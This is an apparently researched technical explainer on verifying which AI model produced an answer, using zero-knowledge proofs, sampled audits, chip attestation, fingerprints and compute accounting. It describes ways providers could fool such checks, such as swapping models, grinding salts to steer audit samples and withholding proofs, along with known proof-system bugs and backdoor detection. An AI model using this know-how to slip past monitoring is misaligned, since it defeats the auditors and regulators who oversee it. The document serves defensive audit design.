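Allen and colleagues divide an automated decision into four parts: what a person wants, the program meant to achieve it, the program's input and its output. They explain that a proof can show that the output came from running the program on the input. The proof does not show that the program does what the person wanted. If the owner of a self-driving car wants it to stop at stop signs, a proof can show that the car's software ran correctly on the camera images, but not that the software recognises every sign.

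A relation for the model alone would omit other parts of M's service, such as the instructions that the provider adds to each question. If the relation accepts any hidden instructions, the provider could add "Reply with the following sentence", followed by a sentence of its choice, and truthfully prove that M wrote that sentence. The relation therefore has to tie the instructions to a commitment that the provider published earlier, and the firm has to check that this commitment stays the same across requests.

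Many services also use a router, which sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. If the provider attaches proofs only to the answers M generated, every proof will pass, no matter how many questions went to other models. The firm needs a rule for which requests must have a proof, and the provider must not choose those requests.

A filter may reword the question before M receives it or delete part of the reply. The proof covers the text that entered and left M, so a firm that compares this text with its own copies will find a mismatch even if the filter was harmless. The provider can avoid this by including the filter in the relation, but if the filter is a second AI model, the proof must cover that model's computation too.

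M may also use tools, such as a database of drug interactions. The result of a lookup enters the proof as an input, and the proof does not show where that result came from. Blockchain developers use components called oracles to bring in outside data, and Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can guarantee only the data's source. If the database lists the wrong dose, the firm could receive a dangerous answer with a valid proof.

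Even if the relation covered the whole service, a proof would not show that an answer was true or safe. M got 88 of every 1,000 questions wrong in its public test, and the provider could prove that M produced those 88 answers as easily as the 912 correct ones.

### Who approved the commitment

If the c_W in the proof matches M's logged record, the firm knows that the answer came from the model the provider registered, but not whether anyone has tested that model. Luck and colleagues describe a procedure in which an auditor tests the model behind a commitment and then approves the commitment, for example by signing it.

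The firm should therefore check who signed c_W. The provider's signature shows only that the provider vouches for the value, and a log operator's receipt shows only that the operator recorded it. A testing laboratory's signature is stronger evidence if the signed statement also lists the tests, the date and the model version. Without these details, the firm can't rule out that the laboratory tested the floating-point version of M through the ordinary API, while the proofs cover the integer version.

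### Committing first and testing afterwards

A proof that a model passed a test is only as useful as the test. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider could certify an accuracy of over 99 per cent for a model that scored under 30 per cent on fresh data. The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof concerns a fixed statement about one particular dataset, whereas an auditor wants to know how the model will perform on new data. Luck and colleagues therefore define security for the whole audit. They keep completeness, binding and zero knowledge from proofs and commitments, and add relaxed knowledge soundness, which means that a provider whose model clearly lacks the required property fails with high probability. It is "relaxed" because the auditor tests a limited sample, so a model that falls just short of the standard may still pass. To meet all four requirements, the provider must commit to the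 model before the auditor draws fresh test examples at random, and then prove the committed model's result on them. The examples are independent of the model because nobody had chosen them when the provider made its commitment.

To check accuracy, the auditor sets the highest acceptable error rate t and a margin δ, and passes the model if its measured error on n examples is at most t + δ. The chance of passing a model whose true error is above t + 2δ is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and so is the chance of failing a model whose true error is at most t.

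Suppose the auditor of M accepts an error rate of 10 per cent and uses 10,000 fresh questions with a margin of 2 percentage points. If M gets at most 1,200 wrong, it passes, and the auditor can conclude that its true error rate is at most 14 per cent. The chance of a wrong verdict is below 0.1 per cent. With 40,000 questions, the margin shrinks to 1 point and the upper limit on the true error rate falls to 12 per cent. With only 1,000 questions, the same confidence requires a margin of about 6.3 points, so a pass would show only that the true error rate is below about 23 per cent.

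If the questions resemble those in the earlier estimate for a benchmark proof, proving 10,000 one-token answers at FlashProve's top speed would take about 26 hours on one H100 GPU and cost about $65. Writing 10,000 new questions would cost far more, and the auditor could not safely reuse them because the provider sees them during the audit. Luck and colleagues consider a secure audit unlikely if it relies on public test data or reuses data that the provider has largely seen. M's score of 0.912 comes from a public test, so the provider would need a new audit to give the firm this kind of guarantee.

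The guarantee applies only to data like the auditor's sample, so a test on adult patients would not support using a tool on children. It is also hard to extend the guarantee to claims about the privacy of training data, because the provider has to choose that data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave the design to future work.

A random test can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* proposes a measure that does not need test questions. It changes the weights in a series of small random steps and records how much the model's errors on its training data grow after each one. If the model has learned general patterns, its errors should grow little. In experiments, the measure flagged overfitted and backdoored models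 that test accuracy had missed. Proving this measure for the VGG-11 image classifier took 89 minutes, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours for proving every training step.

### Which public inputs the proof binds

A proof binds a public input if changing that input makes the proof invalid. For an answer from M, the bound values should include c_W, the question, the answer, the commitment to the provider's instructions and the random seed. The firm should enter its own copies of the question and answer. If its software reads them from the provider's file, the check may succeed for a question the firm never asked.

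The firm can change one character of the question and see whether the verifier rejects the proof. This test catches crude mistakes but not subtle ones, such as the flaw described in LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM*. SP1 is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a general-purpose prover that runs a program and proves that it carried out every instruction correctly. In an earlier version, if the program stopped early, no rule tied the digest of its public output to anything the program had done.

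A related mistake can occur in the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random choices with hash outputs in a non-interactive proof. If the developers leave the public inputs out of the hash, a dishonest prover can adjust the claim without changing the "random" choices. The one-character test would probably not reveal this, so someone has to read the code.

### The 2025 result on Fiat–Shamir

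Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform usually assume that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random function, which no real hash function does. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that such idealised models can lead people to trust schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Before 2025, however, all the known failures involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

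Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found a failure in a standard proof system that was widely studied and used in practice. It is based on GKR, a protocol that uses sumcheck to work back from a calculation's output to its input. For any choice of hash function, they could construct a circuit (a calculation written as additions and multiplications) for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false statement. They also showed that any circuit has a version that computes exactly the same function but for which a chosen false output can pass. The security of such a system therefore depends on how the circuit is written as well as on what it computes.

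Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. That view is reasonable when an independent party wrote the circuit, but a provider that writes the circuit for its own audit could choose a contrived one. The firm should prefer a published circuit that outside specialists have reviewed, and ask for an explanation if the provider changes it.

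### The verification key and its setup

The verifier program reads a verification key, a short file derived from the relation, rather than the relation itself, so checking a proof with the wrong key verifies the wrong claim. An auditor with the source code can rebuild the key and compare it with the one the provider supplied.

Software can also mishandle this link. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), a security review of Google's proof library, lists 13 issues, two of high severity. In one of the two, the library did not check a circuit's identifier when loading the circuit. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) reports a worse flaw in a blockchain with a market value of about $60 million. The verifier took four values from the proof and never compared them with the commitments in its key, so a dishonest prover could have passed off any false statement as proved.

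Some proof systems, including Groth16, also need a trusted setup, in which participants generate the keys from secret random numbers and then destroy the numbers. Anyone who kept all of the secrets could forge proofs. Several people normally contribute in turn, and the setup is safe if at least one of them is honest, so the auditor should ask who took part. Systems built only from hash functions and error-correcting codes need no such secrets.

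zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two live blockchain applications whose developers skipped the last step of the setup. Their verifiers then accepted forged proofs. A thief took about $5,000 from one application, and well-meaning hackers removed about $1.5 million from the other before a thief could. The omission left two values in the verification key identical when they should have differed, which anyone could have seen by opening the file. zkSecurity adds that its own reviews often covered only the code, because clients did not share the deployed system. The firm should therefore ask whether the provider's security review included the key that is actually in use.

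### What the security level means

A security level of 100 bits means that a cheater would need about 2^100 attempts to get a false claim accepted. Sable's failure probability of 2^−103 corresponds to 103 bits. Such figures often depend on conjectures, mathematical statements that researchers believe but have not proved.

Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved several conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes, the encoding that Sable, FlashProve and many other systems use. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, wrote that a system advertised at 100 bits of security "might actually be 80". That would reduce the number of attempts needed to forge a proof by a factor of about a million. At 10^15 attempts per second, a forgery would take 38 years instead of 40 million years.

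Most production systems have not closed this gap. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* stated that deployed systems aim for 128 bits but reach that level only if the remaining conjectures hold. The foundation opened a public contest in which people use AI agents to raise the proven figure for one such problem, and the proof language Lean checks every entry. Kadianakis asked the developers of zkVMs for Ethereum to reach 100 proven bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year. An auditor can likewise ask the provider for both the proven and the conjectured level.

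Other systems depend on different assumptions. Groth16 uses pairings, an operation on elliptic curves, and would fail if somebody found a fast way to solve the underlying mathematical problems. After the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a team that maintains software for the cryptocurrency Zcash urged users to leave an older part of the system that relies on pairings. The proof provides no way to attack cryptography. According to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026), the team called a practical break highly speculative.

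### Flaws in general-purpose provers

A sound protocol can still have a faulty verifier program. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that a dishonest prover could get one of SP1's verifiers to accept a proof of an invalid computation. The proof could state dimensions that did not match the data it contained. The flaw affected releases 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 when certain kinds of proof went directly to that verifier, and version 6.8.1 fixed it.

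Other flaws are in the equations that a zkVM's proofs require every recorded step of a program to satisfy. If an equation is missing, honest runs still give correct results, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem. The flaw shows only when someone deliberately falsifies the record and the verifier still accepts it.

Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them. Three of the bugs let false results pass. RISC Zero, which was already in production and had been through security audits, accepted a proof that dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. Its developers paid a $50,000 reward and moved all their clients to a corrected version.

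A year later, Wen, Ke and colleagues found 14 more bugs, all since fixed, in four of the same six systems (*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, 2026). They also collected 37 bugs that others had reported, 28 of which allowed proofs of false executions. One was a missing range check in OpenVM. The system split the number 4,095 into 255 + 15 × 256 but did not require the multiplier of 256 to be below 16, so a prover could replace 15 with 31 and make the system calculate with 8,191 instead.

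The tool that Wen and colleagues built found 25 of the 37 known bugs. All 12 that it missed were of the dangerous kind, so a prover that passes such a tool's checks may still be unsound.

The program inside the zkVM can also be wrong. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that an AI auditor found a critical flaw in an OpenVM library. The proving system was sound, but programs that used the library could accept false results.

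Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) shows that verification code can accept a proof of a false result. Google had published a proof about the resources needed by a secret quantum computing design. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a proof that Google's verification code accepted under the same key. This proof gave a count of zero for the most resource-intensive operations, though the design used almost six million. The bugs were in Google's counting program, which Google then corrected, and they did not affect its scientific claims. A program that counted M's training operations would need the same scrutiny.

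The right response to a newly published flaw depends on where it is.

| Location of the flaw | Example | What the auditor should do with an old proof |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier program | SP1, October 2026 | Check the same file again with the corrected version |
| Rules of the zkVM | RISC Zero, OpenVM | Ask for a new proof under the corrected rules |
| Program being proved | Google's counting program | Have the program corrected, then ask for a new key and proof |
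| Setup | The two blockchain applications | Have the setup repeated, then ask for a new proof |

A second, independently written verifier protects against errors in the first, but not against a missing rule, because both would check the same incomplete set of rules. Formal proofs about a protocol may not hold for the running code, which may differ from the protocol, as FlashProve's developers acknowledge. Wen and colleagues know of no production zkVM with a published specification complete enough to verify its soundness in full.

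### How fresh the proof is

A proof file doesn't show when the proof was made. The provider could prove an answer in March, replace M in April and show the same file to a customer in October. To prevent this, the firm sends a new random number with each request, and the relation includes it as a public input. The provider cannot have made the proof before it received the number, and it cannot give the same proof to two customers. The number should be separate from the question, because adding it to the text could change M's answer. In an audit on fresh questions, the questions serve the same purpose as the number.

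The approval behind c_W can also go out of date. The laboratory may withdraw its signature after finding a problem, and a provider that uses FlashProve has to replace its commitment after about 16 million requests. Each new commitment needs evidence that it was made from the approved weights.

A firm that keeps proofs for years should also log them when it receives them. If a mathematical breakthrough in 2030 made a proof system easy to break, a log entry from 2026 would show that the proof predated the breakthrough. The entry would not help against a software flaw that already existed in 2026, because the provider could have known about the flaw before anyone published it.

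## Joining the record to the run

A laboratory that tests M cannot tell whether customers later get the same model, a gap that Help Net Security describes for outside evaluators in general. The provider can partly close this gap by adding the weights commitment c_W to M's record, beside the SHA-256 digest. If the commitment is as large as FlashProve's, the record would hold a digest of it instead.

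The provider signs the extended record and registers it in a transparency log. Later documents about M can then refer to the same value:

1. A laboratory draws fresh questions, checks M's proofs on them against c_W, and signs a report that gives c_W, the Merkle root of the questions, the date and the score.
2. Whenever the provider's servers load a model, the provider logs the time and the model's commitment.
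3. The provider sends each answer with a signed log entry that includes c_W, and later proves a sample of the answers.

If a hospital disputes an answer its diagnostic tool gave in September, the firm that built the tool can check the proof against c_W, look for a laboratory report on the same c_W, and use the receipt to confirm that the record existed before September. If c_W differs between any of these documents, they are about different models.

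### What the shared value has to cover

Two services with the same weights can behave differently if they split text into tokens in different ways or choose the next token by different rules. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, note that a commitment fixes "particular weights, not a marketing name". They advise providers to also register the tokenizer version, the rule for choosing tokens and the version of the proving software.

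Scaramuzza and colleagues do something similar in ZKMLOps, their framework for running audits with zero-knowledge proofs. Their commitment covers the compiled calculation, the converted weights and the lookup tables. Every proof includes the commitment as a public input, so if the provider changes any of the three, old proofs no longer match the new commitment.

Even with a well-chosen commitment, the auditor has to trust somebody for most of the links.

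| Link | What supports it | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file to c_W | Both values appear in one signed record | Whoever computed both values from the same file |
| Original model to integer version | Side-by-side tests | That the tests resemble real use |
| Test report to c_W | The laboratory's signature | The laboratory's choice of questions |
| Proved answer to c_W | A proof of inference | The proof system and the verifier program |
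| Unproved answer to c_W | A signed log entry | The provider, within the limits that sampling sets |
| Compute figure to the training run | The provider's signature | The provider, or whoever metered the run |

The provider could prove the first link by hashing the weights inside each proof, but this is slow even with Poseidon. *Artemis* (2024) found that this made proving about 3 to 18 times slower for small models and did not scale to GPT-2, so it proposes faster ways to tie a proof to a public commitment. The link between M's file and c_W needs checking only once per commitment, so a regulator that has the weights could compute both values itself. For FlashProve, the regulator would also need the random numbers the provider used to hide the weights.

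The second link can fail badly without affecting the proofs. When Lim and Yong first converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to whole numbers, the software kept only 12 bits of some important intermediate values, and the model wrote nonsense. A provider could still have produced a valid proof of that computation. With about 24 bits, the converted model's top choice matched the original's at about 85 per cent of 334,705 positions in a test text. M's record should include such a comparison.

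### How many answers to prove

Proving every answer would cost 72 to 94 times as much as serving it, so the provider will prove only a sample. Suppose a cheaper model writes a fraction f of the answers. A randomly chosen answer comes from M with probability 1 − f, and n independently chosen answers all come from M with probability (1 − f)^n. The auditor therefore catches the provider with probability:

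1 − (1 − f)^n

If the substitution rate f is 1 per cent and the auditor checks n = 300 proofs, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. For the same chance at other rates, the auditor needs roughly 3/f proofs. The exact number is 59 at a rate of 5 per cent and 2,995 at 0.1 per cent.

Proving 1 per cent of requests at FlashProve's measured overhead would add 72 to 94 per cent to the provider's GPU bill. The chance of detection depends on the number of proofs, not on the percentage of requests proved. A provider with a million requests a day would make 10,000 proofs, far more than the 300 in the example. A provider with 1,000 requests a day would make ten, which would have only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent substitution. The auditor should therefore set the number of proofs instead of a percentage.

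At FlashProve's top speed, generating 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens each takes about 47 minutes on one H100 and costs less than $2 at the rental price used earlier. The auditor has to download about 5.6 GB of files, and checking them takes about an hour and three quarters on a single thread.

The formula covers all of the provider's answers. If a provider used the cheaper model only for one hospital group that accounts for 0.1 per cent of requests, 300 proofs would have a 26 per cent chance of detecting the substitution. Customers who need protection should have samples drawn from their own answers.

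The number of proofs needed also depends on the penalty. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, reason that a provider has no incentive to cheat if (1 − P) × gain is less than P × penalty, where P is the chance of detection. If P is 95 per cent, a penalty of just over 5 per cent of the gain is enough. If P is 26 per cent, the penalty has to be nearly three times the gain.

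### Keeping the provider from steering the sample

The calculation holds only if the provider fixed its answers before anyone chose the sample and could not predict the choice. M's provider can fix them by registering the Merkle root of each hour's log entries. The auditor then publishes a random number that determines which answers the provider must prove.

Deriving the sample from the root itself would be simpler, but it would let the provider cheat by trial and error. The provider could change the salt in one log entry, which changes the root and therefore the sample, and repeat this until the sample contained no substituted answers. With f = 1 per cent and 300 proofs, this would take about 20 attempts on average, each needing only a few hashes.

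Lim and Yong demonstrated a similar attack on their own system, which proves randomly chosen pieces of a single answer. On a laptop, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds for GPT-2. They conclude that the random number must come from outside and that each request may have only one accepted commitment. If the provider could register several versions of the hour's log and pick one later, or retry to get a fresh sample, it would have the same advantage as before.

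The auditor also has to decide in advance how to treat missing proofs. Suppose it excuses up to three in a sample of 300 as technical faults. A provider that substituted 1 per cent of its answers would have three substitutes in the sample on average, so it could often withhold the proofs for all of them. The chance of detection would fall from 95 to 35 per cent.

Even an honest provider's ordinary floating-point replies almost never pass an exact proof, so M's provider must serve the integer version to the customers whose answers it may have to prove. It must also keep the questions and random values until the auditor has drawn the sample, which is a reason to draw it soon after each hour ends. Answers missing from the log cannot enter the sample, so customers still need to check their signed entries against the log.

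An auditor can save more by checking only part of each chosen answer. For TinyLlama, Lim and Yong proved seven of 47 pieces in 22 per cent of the time needed to prove them all. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-70B, they proved five of 163 pieces in 21 minutes, though the model could handle only eight tokens. Three of the five pieces were chosen at random, so a provider that falsified a single piece would escape detection about 98 per cent of the time. A provider that swapped the whole model would falsify nearly every piece and be caught at once.

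They also combined 12 requests into one proof, which took less than a sixth of the estimated time for separate proofs. But the requests share one random choice of pieces, so they do not count as 12 independent checks. The prototype does not hide the weights, so it cannot be used for M.

### Cheaper ways to link an answer to a model

Several other methods can support answers that have no proof. They usually require less computation than proofs, but the auditor has to trust more people or accept a statistical result.

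| Method | Cost | Whom or what the auditor trusts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | About 15 per cent more computing time | The chip maker and the program in the protected area | Somebody extracts a signing key or finds a flaw in the chip |
| Re-execution | One extra run per checked answer | A second party that has the weights | The parties collude, or rounding changes the answer |
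| Fingerprints of internal values | Less than one extra run per checked answer | A party with the weights, and a measured gap between models | A substitute stays within the gap |
| Hidden test tokens | Much slower than ordinary inference | A list of expected results and, in some versions, servers that do not collude | The provider skips work and happens to include the test tokens |

### Hardware attestation and audits inside a chip

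The protected area of a chip encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs there. When a program starts, the chip hashes the program and its configuration and signs a report. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), an outsider then checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the hash belongs to an approved program, and that the report includes a random number the outsider sent.

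For M, the program also has to hash the weights it loads and include the digest in the report. Reports in the protocol by Chan and colleagues cover the question, the answer, a random number and the program's hash, but contain no separate weights digest. They therefore identify the model only if the program itself contains the weights or can load no others.

A laboratory can run a whole test this way. It sends encrypted questions into the protected area, and the provider loads M's weights there. The program runs the test, and the chip signs a report containing the digests of the weights and test file, and the score. The laboratory never holds the weights, and it can reuse the questions because the provider never sees them. Reuse is not safe when the provider has to prove each answer, since it then sees the questions. The test can also use the floating-point model, long texts and a second model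 as grader, all of which are difficult for current proofs.

Bicakci proposes a similar signed record for a public agency that scores grant applications with AI. The record would link the original application, the cleaned-up text that the model received, the model and scoring rules, and the result. Bicakci stresses that the record would not show whether the score was fair.

Chan and colleagues at the company DGrid AI put the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chips at about 15 per cent. Protected areas have a history of side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from effects such as timing. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could produce valid reports about programs that never ran.

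To limit this risk, Chan and colleagues combine attestation of every answer with proofs of at most 1 per cent of answers. They claim near-normal speed based on simulations, but they also say that a proof takes more than 1,000 times as long as inference, so proving even 1 per cent would take more than ten times the ordinary computation. With FlashProve's overhead, the combined design would take about 1.9 to 2.1 times the ordinary computation, which makes it more realistic now than when they proposed it.

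Providers have their own reasons to adopt such hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that verifiable inference also helps developers detect tampering by insiders. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents protected hardware as a way to secure model weights and users' data.

### Running the answer again

A second party with M's weights can rerun a question and compare the answers. Repeating 1 per cent of the requests adds about 1 per cent to the serving cost, far less than proving them would. The second party would have to be a regulator or a laboratory bound by confidentiality, and both sides would need to control rounding so that honest runs match.

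If the two parties disagree, a referee can recompute a single operation instead of the whole calculation. Chan and colleagues describe a procedure in which the parties compare their intermediate results halfway through the model, then halfway through the part where they differ, and so on. For a model with 80 layers, about seven comparisons identify the layer where the results first diverge. The parties then search within that layer for the operation the referee will recompute.

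Xia and colleagues note that this arrangement needs only one honest party among several, but an outsider cannot check the result alone. Earlier systems of this kind typically allowed seven days for objections, which is too long for a medical decision. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes other schemes in which several machines run every request and accept the majority's answer. They multiply the computation by the number of machines and fail if most of the machines collude.

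### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

The statistical tests described earlier compare only the text of the answers. The provider can make checking more precise by also recording a short fingerprint of M's internal values. In TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues' system, a fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 200-token answer needs about 1.8 KB. The checker runs the finished text through the model, which is faster than generating it, and compares the resulting internal values with the fingerprint. In their experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

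Activation-DiFR, a similar method from MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers, detects when a model's weights have been compressed to 4 bits, using only two output tokens. Both results cover only the substitutions the researchers tried, so a substitute built to imitate the fingerprints might still go undetected.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) adds a commitment. The provider puts all the internal values into a Merkle tree, and the verifier asks to see a small part of them. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The method is this fast because it relies on the statistical assumption that different models produce clearly different internal values. The provider also has to reveal some of its weights with each proof, so M's provider would probably refuse.

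### Checks borrowed from private inference

Some systems let customers use a model without showing the provider their question. In secure multi-party computation, for example, several servers each work on a scrambled share of the question. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* uses this secrecy to check which model ran.

The customer hides three test tokens at random positions in the question and blocks influence between them and the rest of the text. The provider cannot tell which tokens are the test, so it has to process every token with the right model. The customer then compares the model's raw scores for the three tokens with a list that a trusted party prepared in advance.

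In the paper's experiments, repeated honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on its distance measure. A single step of fine-tuning produced a distance of at least 471, and 8-bit compression produced at least 3,499. A threshold between 15 and 20 separated the honest runs from these changes. A provider that processed only a random half of the tokens would pass the check about one time in eight for each new token, so it would almost never pass on every token of a long answer.

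The extra tokens add little overhead, but private inference is slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a time of 22.1 seconds to generate one token with Llama-2-7B. The paper describes one version of its method as about 15 times faster than the best proofs available at the time, a comparison that predates FlashProve. The method suits customers who already need to hide their questions.

Private computation can also connect an answer to the training data. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system that gives the customer a receipt covering the training data, the model, the question and the answer. If the answer later proves harmful, the customer can ask for an audit, such as a search for the training records that influenced it. Several parties run the audit without seeing each other's data, and the receipt shows whether they supplied the original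 inputs. The honest parties can identify a party that sabotages the audit.

### What the ZKMLOps comparison shows

Scaramuzza and colleagues compared several of these methods by the resources and trust they require. They measured ordinary inference, sampling and full proofs on an Apple computer, and took the figures for protected hardware and multi-party computation from other papers.

| Method | Model | Cost | Trust required |
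|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | Logistic regression, 110 parameters | 4.7 microseconds | The provider |
| Proofs of 0.1 per cent of requests | Same | 1.49 ms per request | Cryptography and the sample |
| Proofs of 10 per cent of requests | Same | 58.8 ms per request | Cryptography and the sample |
| Proof of every request | Same | 594 ms per request | Cryptography |
| Protected hardware | VGG-16, an image classifier | 1.05 to 2 times ordinary inference | The chip maker |
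| Multi-party computation | ResNet-50, an image classifier | 30 seconds per request | Two parties that do not collude |

They recommend full proofs when an auditor asks about a single result and may need to check the evidence months later. They prefer sampling for a continuous stream of requests, and they recommend protected hardware when the auditor trusts the chip maker.

These recommendations are sensible, but the numbers are of little use for a model like M. Generating a proof for a 110-parameter model takes about 126,000 times as long as running it, mostly because even a tiny proof has a large fixed overhead. FlashProve's factor of 72 to 94 is a better guide for large models.

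The sampling figures are also unreliable, because each run had only 300 requests, and at a rate of 0.1 per cent most runs would contain no proof. For a second small model, sampling at that rate appeared to take less computation than ordinary inference, almost certainly because none of the runs included a proof. The paper describes the 0.1 per cent figure for logistic regression as four orders of magnitude below the figure for full proofs, but its numbers give a factor of about 400.

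ZKMLOps also leaves what Scaramuzza and colleagues call the "deployment integrity gap", where a provider could keep making valid proofs about the approved model while customers use another one. They suggest closing the gap with hardware attestation, signed logs of the models that servers load, or a hash chain of every answer, tied to the commitment. The logs and the hash chain still depend on honest entries, so M's provider would need to combine them with sampling.

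### Showing that no other run took place

All of these methods check work that the provider has declared. A regulator may also need to know that the provider didn't train a larger model in secret, or add undeclared training to M. M's record and a proof of its declared run could both be correct even if the provider had done either. To find out, the regulator needs an account of all the work done on all the provider's chips.

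Suppose the chips together can sustain 10^18 operations per second. In a year they could perform about 3.2×10^25 operations, and M's declared run would account for a quarter of that. If the provider shows that serving customers took another 60 per cent, that leaves 15 per cent unexplained, or about 4.7×10^24 operations. Added to M's training, these would bring the total to nearly 1.3×10^25, above the AI Act's threshold. To rule that out, the provider would have to account for all but about 6 per cent of its capacity.

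*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that could supply such an account. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see all data and instructions going in and out. These processors would sign statements about their chips' work and combine them into a total. A regulator could learn that a model took fewer than 10^25 operations without learning the exact figure. The chips could also show that nobody had used a particular set of them to train a model above that threshold. If someone tried to open an enclosure, the chip would erase its signing key.

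The proposal still depended on unsolved technical problems in 2025, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. The guarantee would also cover only chips with the new hardware. The provider could train on older chips or rent others abroad, just as it could move a run away from a cluster where an auditor had installed a network device. The regulator would therefore need a list of chips compiled from sales records and inspections.

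The account must also classify the work correctly, because a provider could report secret training as answering customer requests. The regulator could pick random periods and ask for evidence that the chips were running M on requests in the log. Counting only training would miss systems made more capable by using more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts.

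Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use. Fifteen already have commercial components in production, but none is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the system itself. A company is easier to check, because a regulator has legal power over it.
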